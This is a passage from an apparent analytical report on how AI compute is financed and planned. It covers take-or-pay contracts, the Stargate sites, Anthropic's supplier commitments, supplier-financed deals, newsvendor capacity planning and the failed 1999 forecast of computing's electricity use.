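| Long-term power purchase | Paying more than the later market price | A late or costly plant | Generation | Transmission, grid connection |
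| Utility tariff for large users | Minimum bills | Lines built for users who never come | Speculative requests in the queue | Turbines, power lines |
| Training programme | Trainees leave for a competitor | Empty places on the course | Skilled trades, years later | This year's crews |

A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it:

payment = max(agreed minimum, price × use)

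Suppose a developer commits to spending at least $100 million a year on chaptered chip time at $3 per chip-hour, enough for about 33 million hours. If it uses only 20 million, it still pays $100 million, or $5 for each hour used. In return, the supplier must keep the chips available. The supplier can also show lenders that it has a customer who must pay.

A buyer that prepays is lending to its supplier. At a 9% annual cost of capital, paying $1 billion two years early costs the buyer about $188 million. Prepaying may be worth that cost for memory, since all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are effectively sold out.

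In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power from Three Mile Island for 20 years, which gave the plant's owner, Constellation, a reason to spend about $1.6 billion on restarting it. Microsoft could end up overpaying if power becomes cheaper elsewhere, and Constellation bears the risk of a late restart. The plant will supply the regional grid, so Microsoft's data centres still need their own connections to it.

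Utilities have also begun to use take-or-pay terms. Since 2025, AEP Ohio has charged new data centres above 25 MW for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A campus that reserved 1 GW but drew only half of it would pay for 0.85 GW. AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centres then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many requests were speculative.

Training agreements take the longest to help, because electricians need four or five years of training. A company that pays for that training may then lose the electricians to a competitor, so each company has a reason to let others pay. After its dispute with Arizona's unions, TSMC signed an agreement with the state's building trades council in December 2023 on training, safety and local hiring. A union can help sooner by sending members from other regions.

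### Stargate

Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, has a separate set of contracts for each site. The table is based on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). OpenAI will use all seven sites.

| Site | Builder | Owner of the chips | Main power source | Planned GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | Grid and on-site gas | 1.2 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | On-site gas | 2.0 |
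| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle | On-site gas | 2.2 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | Mostly new plants built by SB Energy | 1.2 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 70% solar, wind and batteries | 1.3 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | Local utility | 1.4 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Probably the grid | Up to 0.3 |

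In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW. Stargate had about 0.3 GW running that month, all of it at Abilene, so "securing" evidently meant signing contracts.

Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, or about 0.9 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, which would bring the total to 1.2 GW. But on 23 November Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete", so the total may be lower. At Shackelford, Oracle expected the first racks within weeks. Stargate was therefore running roughly a tenth of the 9.6 GW in the table.

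Most of the other sites are due by the end of 2028, so they would have to add 8.4 GW in about 25 months. Abilene added about 1 GW in 13 months, so four sites would have to grow at that rate at the same time, starting now.

Oracle bears much of the financial risk in its contract with OpenAI, because it would still owe its lenders and landlords if OpenAI couldn't pay. The contract is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*. Press reports in 2025 linked it to 4.5 GW, which works out at $13 million per megawatt a year, about the rate OpenAI paid for rented computing in 2025. Oracle has to buy chips and rent buildings before most of that money arrives. After raising another $20 billion in November, it insisted it had all the funding it needed, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded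 after its $20bn raise*.

The lease for the New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, deals with late power in some detail. An unnamed source described the terms to Reuters, whose report appeared as BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026):

- Oracle, as the tenant, has to secure the power.
- Oracle can't end the lease under any circumstances.
- Oracle pays the cost of the project's debt.
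- Blue Owl, the investment firm behind the developer, earns 9% a year on about $3 billion of its own money during construction, and about 11% afterwards.
- If events beyond Oracle's control delay the site, the lower rent lasts longer. The higher rent starts later but still runs for its full term.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* recounts how New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to the site in March 2026. Oracle invoked the delay clause in September, although it said the project was still on schedule for 2028. The clause is worth little because the difference between 9% and 11% on $3 billion is $60 million a year, while Oracle would still pay the lower rent and the debt, and OpenAI would have no computing from the site.

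In March, OpenAI also dropped the part of the plan that would have expanded Abilene to 2.1 GW, and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW. Crusoe could replace OpenAI because computing was scarce and another company could use the same site. In a weaker market, Crusoe might have had to cut the rent or stop building.

Contracts for on-site power also depend on permits. According to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power* (2026), Shackelford's power supplier had a permit for only 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs, until November, when Texas approved 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW. Cleanview argues that on-site power has been neither fast nor cheap for Stargate. Amazon's grid-powered Indiana site for Anthropic passed 1 GW in March 2026, months before Stargate's Abilene site. Problems with power and cooling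 equipment also shut Abilene down for days at a time in its first winter.

Crusoe's chief executive says its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips. A finished building with a power supply usually costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. At the example campus, the extra $9 billion or so would equal the cost of leaving servers idle for about two years, so on-site power would have to open the campus about two years sooner to pay for itself, not counting any savings on electricity. The comparison is rough, because a gas plant at $2,500 per kilowatt accounts for only $2.5 billion of the difference, and Crusoe's figure probably includes other things.

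### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic published many of its supply terms in October and November 2026, before it sold shares to the public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the exit rights and end dates from the first filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended minimums for the three large cloud companies.

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
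|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google doesn't fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon doesn't fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | As above, and it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
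| Google and others, for more TPUs | $125–150 billion, estimated | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, price and other conditions |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. But it pays only as the suppliers deliver, so if a data centre is late, Anthropic has less computing power than it planned for but doesn't pay for the missing capacity while it waits.

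Press totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $895 billion, partly because some include chip leases and deals that may never take effect. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the amended filing is in deals that either side might end or that depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing. Nscale, a cloud company, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise money. Lambda, another cloud company, must secure a site lease or $34.9 billion of its deal lapses. Anthropic wouldn't owe that money if the deal lapsed, but it also wouldn't have those chips to run models on.

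Anthropic says that using several kinds of chip lets it match each task to the most suitable hardware and makes its service more resilient. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, it now runs Claude on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, with software that took years to build. Having several suppliers makes it easier to leave one that is late or expensive, but it doesn't protect Anthropic from a shortage at TSMC, which makes all four companies' chips.

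Most of the main suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic warns investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". SpaceX, which owns xAI, can also end its agreements on 90 days' notice. If it did, Anthropic would lose computing worth up to $3.1 billion a month, long before it could build a replacement.

Anthropic has a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure land, buildings and power, and Anthropic leases the chips. It reserves the buildings early but waits to choose the chips until it knows more about its needs. Some of its power terms run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for about five (Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic could therefore still have to pay for about 15 years of power after it returns the first chips.

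The greater danger is that revenue falls while the payments stay the same. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure. About $5.0 billion of that went on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than its long-term supply. A 30% fall in revenue would have had these effects:

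| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Computing per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 58 cents |
| Revenue 30% lower | $11.87 billion | $9.86 billion | 83 cents |
| The same, without short-term computing | $11.87 billion | $4.86 billion | 41 cents |

The expensive short-term computing therefore also works as insurance, because Anthropic can drop it first, though notice periods would delay the benefit. This insurance covers less each year as long-term commitments grow. Cape Fear Advisors lists $29.2 billion in long-term payments for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, excluding leases that haven't started. The 2028 figure is about $11 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's whole computing bill in the third quarter of 2026.

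### AMD's shares for OpenAI's orders

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD's chips. In return, AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first shares when AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and the rest as its purchases grow to 6 GW. AMD's share price must also pass a series of thresholds, the last at $600.

At $600 each, all the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. That is more than half the cost of the example campus, so the warrant could amount to a large discount, which AMD's shareholders would pay for by owning less of the company. However, OpenAI can't use the shares to pay for the first chips because it receives them only after delivery, and it would miss out on most of them if orders stopped at 1 GW.

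AMD made a similar deal with Meta. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that AMD booked a $1.1 billion cost for the two warrants in the third quarter of 2026, as deliveries began, and that OpenAI and Meta could eventually own about a sixth of the company.

The deal gives OpenAI a second large source of chips, and AMD a customer big enough to justify reserving more of TSMC's output. It doesn't provide anywhere to run the chips. In November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave promised OpenAI 457 MW of AMD computing for six years, about 8% of the deal's 6 GW. But Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) notes that TensorWave had only 35 MW installed. The company has to expand its capacity about 13-fold by early 2028, and it hasn't named the sites.

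Nvidia's announcement with OpenAI in September 2025 was much less firm. They signed a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of systems, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed them. Two months later, Nvidia told investors that it might never reach a final agreement. A planner who had added those 10 GW to Nvidia's order book would have counted chips that OpenAI had not yet agreed to buy.

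### Circular financing

Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion even though no user has paid for anything. Other suppliers may then build factories to meet demand that depends on the investment continuing. Telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lent to their customers in the late 1990s and lost heavily when many of those customers failed.

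Suppliers reply that they are sharing a risk that banks would either refuse or charge more to take. A chipmaker may judge the loan better than a bank can, because it knows how useful its products are and can find another buyer for them. The money also lets construction start years before the developer's revenue could pay for it.

Who ultimately pays for a computing contract matters more than whether the supplier has invested in its customer. In 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more, while Amazon bought $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion. Leaving out earlier investments, those sums are at most 25% of Anthropic's minimum spending with Google and 18% of its minimum with Amazon. AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and supply it with 2 GW of chips (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*).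 At the example campus's prices for servers and networks, 2 GW would cost about $37 billion. Most of the money for these contracts therefore has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's customers already pay it more than its computing costs, so the charge that its demand is artificial looks weak for now. The charge is harder to dismiss for the later years of the contracts, which rely on growth that hasn't happened yet.

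Broadcom's support for Anthropic is closer to what the critics describe. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion, or to $1.90 billion at the 13% rate for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Broadcom thus has a customer for its chips but no cash yet for the rent covered by notes. According to Forkast, it has also guaranteed the resale value of chips that back about $30 billion of other debt.

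In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a 10 GW campus that SB Energy is building in Ohio, with the first 800 MW due in 2028. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. If OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant replaces it, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the loss on a sale. The guarantee lets SB Energy's lenders rely on Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's.

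AMD and Nvidia have taken opposite risks. AMD gives up the most when its share price is high and OpenAI has bought all 6 GW. Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI failed and no other tenant wanted the site, and Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling at the same time. Its guarantee makes construction in Ohio easier to finance today but would make a downturn worse for Nvidia.

Supplier financing adds computing capacity only where money is the limit. SB Energy still has to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for the Ohio campus, and Nvidia still has to get the chips from TSMC.

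## Planning capacity when demand is uncertain

Developers have to order computing one to three years before they know how much of it their customers will want. If they order too little, they turn customers away, and if they order too much, they pay for idle chips, often for years if they have signed take-or-pay contracts. Anthropic had too little computing in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that the downtime pushed some business customers to competitors.

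### How much to build

Economists call this choice the *newsvendor problem*, after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The best amount to order depends on how the cost of being one unit short compares with the cost of having one unit unused.

Take some invented figures. Each gigawatt that a developer lacks for a year costs it $12 billion in lost profit, and each gigawatt that sits idle for a year costs it $6 billion. One more gigawatt is worth building as long as:

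12 × (chance that customers need it) > 6 × (chance that it sits idle)

The developer should stop when the two sides are equal:

chance that capacity covers demand = cost of being short ÷ (cost of being short + cost of being idle) = 12 ÷ (12 + 6) = 67%

It should therefore build up to the 67th percentile of its demand forecast. Suppose the forecast for 2029 is lognormal (a bell curve stretched towards high values) with a median of 10 GW, a 10% chance of less than 4.6 GW and a 10% chance of more than 21.6 GW. The 67th percentile is then 12.9 GW.

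Being a dollar short of computing may cost an AI company roughly twice as much as having a dollar of it idle. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described a simplified AI company that spends $50 billion on computing for customers and earns $150 billion in revenue from it. That company would lose $2 of profit for each dollar of computing it was short and $1 for each dollar that sat idle.

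Researchers can use spare chips. If research recovers half their cost, the idle cost falls to $3 billion and the target rises to the 80th percentile, or 16.6 GW. But Amodei expects diminishing returns from extra research computing, so the first spare gigawatt is worth more than the fifth. A developer can also rent out what it doesn't need, as long as other companies still want it. In a general slump, rents would fall when the developer most needed the income.

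### Why the risk of bankruptcy lowers the answer

The newsvendor rule maximises average profit, so it treats a $50 billion loss as only ten times as bad as a $5 billion loss, even though the larger loss could put the company out of business.

Suppose the developer spends all its profit from busy chips on staff and research, so it has to pay for idle ones out of its reserves. Reserves of $24 billion would cover four idle gigawatts for a year. If it builds 12.9 GW, there is a 43% chance that demand is below 8.9 GW and it fails. To keep the chance of failure at 10%, it can build only 8.6 GW, which is 4 GW more than the bottom of its forecast (4.6 GW).

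| Reserves | Idle capacity it can survive | Most it should build | Percentile of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 2 GW | 6.6 GW | 25th |
| $24 billion | 4 GW | 8.6 GW | 40th |
| $36 billion | 6 GW | 10.6 GW | 54th |
| $50 billion or more | Over 8 GW | 12.9 GW | 67th |

Two companies with the same demand forecast should build different amounts if one has much more cash. A hyperscaler with a profitable cloud business can follow the newsvendor rule, while a young developer may have to build less than its own median forecast.

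Amodei made the same argument with Anthropic's figures. The company began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualised revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but with fivefold growth it would reach only $250 billion. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue came to even $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

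This is a strong argument against betting everything on tenfold growth, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have bought, say, twice as much capacity as it did. Amodei said the company had bought enough for strong growth, though not for another tenfold rise, and that high profit margins gave it a buffer.

### Whether longer lead times will slow growth

A longer lead time widens the range of demand that a forecast must cover. If demand grows by a factor of 2 to 4 each year, it will be 2 to 4 times today's level next year and 8 to 64 times today's level in three years. The high end of the range is twice the low end after one year and eight times the low end after three.

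In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that planning capacity for uncertain demand gets harder as developers grow, because each increase in scale requires a type of construction that takes longer.

| Developer's investment in computing | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | Half a year |
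| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Between $30 million and $300 billion, the lead time rises by four to five years, or about a year for each tenfold step. This estimate is rough, since another passage in the essay uses eight months. Epoch AI expected investors to fund one step, wait to see what it earned, and then fund the next, so longer lead times would make each wait longer. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and growth of about 2.2-fold a year would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. To account for the longer waits, Epoch AI moved its estimate to 2035.

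This can be checked against data from 2026. The older single-site figures below come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*.

| Measure | Older figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at the largest site | Doubled every 9 months | Doubles every 7 months |
| Power at the largest site | Doubled every 13 months | Doubles every 10 months |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 2.2-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
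| Computing power sold worldwide | About 6-fold in 2023 | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |

The first three measures sped up when, according to the essay, they should have slowed down. Worldwide sales growth did slow, but before the essay appeared, as the first rush for Nvidia's H100 ended. There have been some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

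Individual sites also progressed faster than the essay expected. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, with more than 1.5 GW, in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, which would make it the world's largest site.

Investors have financed AI capacity ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the programme in November 2025, and lenders agreed to much of the debt before its revenue jumped in 2026.

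The slowdown may still come. In the June list, the record capacity of a single site was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and then not rise again until October 2027. From July 2026 to January 2028, it would double about every 10 months instead of every seven. This slowdown could be only apparent, because Epoch AI may not know about every site or expansion due in 2027.

The essay also assumes that a single developer needs a new chip factory once it has invested $300 billion. But all developers share the same factories, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The industry has therefore reached the bottom row of the essay's table, which is consistent with TSMC's shortage and its plans to open factories in 2028. If longer lead times slow the growth of computing, the effect will probably appear first in chips and turbines,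 since data centres are still going up quickly.

### Committing in stages

A developer can put off its most expensive decisions until it knows more about demand. The table divides the example campus into eight equal buildings, like Abilene's. The $0.2 billion for the first stage is an assumption.

| Month | Decision | Cost | Committed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Land, permits, grid application, transformer deposits | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
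| 6 | First building | $1.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 12 | Servers for the first building | $2.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 18 | Seven more buildings and their servers | $23.6 billion | $27.2 billion |

Before the decision in month 18, the developer has committed only 13% of the total. Suppose it could recover half of what it has committed, and there is a 30% chance that it no longer wants the campus by then. In that case, it would lose $1.8 billion if it had committed in stages and $13.6 billion if it had committed everything at the start. Committing in stages therefore saves an average of about $3.5 billion, which is 30% of the difference.

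Staging also costs money if it makes the campus open later. At the invented $12 billion a year, each month of delay costs $1 billion in the 70% of cases where demand holds up. Staging is therefore worthwhile in this example if it delays the campus by less than five months. With chips, the delay could easily be longer, because TSMC may already have promised its output to companies that ordered earlier.

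How much staged investment protects each party depends on whether that party can stop at each stage. Lenders are releasing the $34.5 billion for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so the debt stays in line with the equipment that secures it. But Anthropic has already committed to lease the systems for five years, so the instalments protect the lenders more than they protect Anthropic.

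Anthropic gets more flexibility from being able to move work between different kinds of chip. According to Machine Heart's *How AI Companies Spending Billions*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, combines this flexibility with planning for a range of scenarios, which he calls a "cone of uncertainty".

### Why spare sites are worth having

Land, a place in the grid queue and transformers cost little compared with chips, but a developer can wait years for them. If one of them is missing when the chips arrive, the chips sit idle. Running short therefore costs far more than holding a spare, so under the newsvendor rule the developer should keep a reserve.

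Suppose a developer has ordered chips for four campuses like the one in the example. Each site has a 20% chance of being late, and each late site costs $2.2 billion because its servers sit idle for six months. Preparing a spare site costs $0.2 billion. The spare helps only if it is on time and at least one of the other four sites is late.

| Sites already held | Chance that fewer than four are ready | Average saving from one more site | Cost of one more site |
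|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | $1.05 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 5 | 26% | $0.47 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 6 | 10% | $0.18 billion | $0.2 billion |

The developer should hold six sites for its four campuses, but it shouldn't order chips for all six, because two sets of idle servers would cost it about $9 billion a year.

The calculation assumes that delays at different sites are independent. Texas's audit of up to 300 projects shows that one decision can delay many sites at once, so a spare site in the same state may be little help. Anthropic's five data centre projects with the cloud company Fluidstack, which total 1.43 GW of power for computers, spread this risk across several developers and power markets. Epoch AI notes that each developer also brought a site with power and permits already secured, so all five could be built in parallel.

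Spare sites also add to the speculative requests in the grid queue. Under minimum charges like AEP Ohio's, a developer could owe years of payments for a site it held only as a backup.

### How the bets have turned out

In December 2025, Amodei suggested that some AI companies were taking too much risk by committing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors, and that he had the impression some had "not written down the spreadsheet". OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic significantly fewer.

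By spring, people at several frontier developers were worried they hadn't spent enough, according to *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026). Some developers had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure power, chips or leases in time. Even OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free computing capacity for other work.

Anthropic's revenue then grew faster than the rate Amodei had called too risky to bet on. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have given about $42 billion by mid-August, but third-quarter revenue came to $68 billion at an annual rate. Because Anthropic had been cautious, it had to rely on expensive short-term computing, but it could afford to.

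OpenAI now faces the opposite problem. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and about 20% below plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI reportedly expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the current rate. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

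Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting problem, but OpenAI's spending commitments would make one hard to absorb. *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the commitments at $750 billion of computing through 2030, though Radar Digital is a small news site and the figure needs a better source. If all of that falls due between 2027 and 2030, it averages about $188 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's present revenue. Anthropic's listed long-term payments for 2028 are $44.4 billion, about two-thirds of its present revenue. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's figure excludes leases that haven't started.

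Anthropic has also become much less cautious since February. Its November filing listed up to $895 billion of commitments, which is more than the total reported for OpenAI, though some are conditional and they run for longer than OpenAI's. Amodei's argument for caution was about committing to capacity before the revenue arrived, and Anthropic now has far more revenue.

According to the Journal, the slowdown is partly due to users' poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Forlini also notes that Google has been gaining users and that Anthropic is strong among businesses, so some of the demand OpenAI expected may have gone to its competitors. One developer's demand is harder to predict than the whole industry's, so cloud companies that rent to several developers have an advantage.

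### How far borrowing can stretch

Even a developer with a good forecast needs someone to pay for construction before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI argued in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its best evidence was that investors lent $4.5 billion for Anthropic's TPUs without any backing from Broadcom, accepting the risk of Anthropic failing in return for a higher interest rate. They charged 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on a larger loan that Broadcom backed and that had priority for repayment.

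An article in The Information about a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda described capital, rather than computing, as the main bottleneck. Those companies lack a hyperscaler's cash flow, so money may well be scarcer for them than for Amazon or Google. The two views are compatible if finance limits weaker borrowers first.

Conditions have worsened since August. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is more likely to spread to another. According to the Bank's figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales will more than double this year to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their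 debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, and the Bank thinks these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue.

Investors have changed their expectations often. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November before prices partly recovered. On 4 December, after the report on OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia 8%, although the Senate hearing of Nvidia's chief executive the day before had also hurt its shares. Anthropic's shares barely moved that day and were 45% above their offer price, so investors were still distinguishing between AI companies.

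Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and the Bank thinks AI borrowing may itself be pushing up interest rates. If a developer borrows the full $27 billion for the example campus, each extra percentage point of interest costs $270 million a year, nearly two-thirds as much as the campus's electricity. A strong developer could pay that, but it would be a bigger problem if lenders refused to lend. OpenAI's trouble with its funding round suggests that investors are becoming more selective. However, the Bank is warning about what could happen in a shock, and hyperscalers were still borrowing on a very large scale in November.

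### The 1999 forecast of computing's electricity use

Developers and utilities have reason to distrust confident forecasts. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that it was "now reasonable to project that half of the electric grid" would power the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the dispute that followed. People often repeat the claim with a deadline of 2020, as Lovins (2025) does in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, but the original forecast was for about 2009.

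It was badly wrong. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to a presentation on the website of NASEO, the association of state energy officials. That figure excludes home and office computers, but they couldn't have made up the difference. Lovins reports that the share was still only about 4.5% by 2024.

The main error was in the starting figures. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their co-authors replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts, and that the article had counted twice as many business PCs as there were. Huber and Mills estimated that 12 hours online a week used about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That much use comes to 624 kilowatt-hours at 1,000 watts and 94 at 150 watts.

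The forecast that computing would use half of US electricity within ten years assumed that computing already used 13% and that total electricity use was rising 3% a year. Reaching half therefore required computing's use to grow about 18% annually, and AI's power use has been growing much faster than that. The mistake was the 13% starting figure. A planner who questioned only the growth rate would have missed it, though measurements with a cheap power meter could have revealed it.

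The authors were not reliable judges of their own forecast. About four years later, in an article now on the Manhattan Institute's site, they maintained that later research had confirmed their conclusions. Forecasters have also generally tended to guess too high. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) describes a review that found many major studies had overestimated U.S. energy use in 2000 because they gave too little weight to surprises.

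None of this shows that today's forecasts for AI are too high. Chipmakers publish the power ratings of their accelerators, and Epoch AI can check the construction of large sites by satellite, so forecasts now start from much better figures than they did in 1999. Demand can also be higher than expected, as it was for the developers who ran short of computing in spring 2026.

According to Lovins, investors paid for the bad forecasts in that episode, when power companies built hundreds of unneeded plants. He warns that another overbuild could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He has long argued for efficiency over new power stations, so he isn't neutral either, but his remedy would be useful whichever side is right. He wants regulators to make data centre developers guarantee their payments for power with bonds or insurance. An insurer would then have to price the risk that a developer can't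 pay, so a developer with a doubtful forecast would learn of the problem before anyone built the plant.
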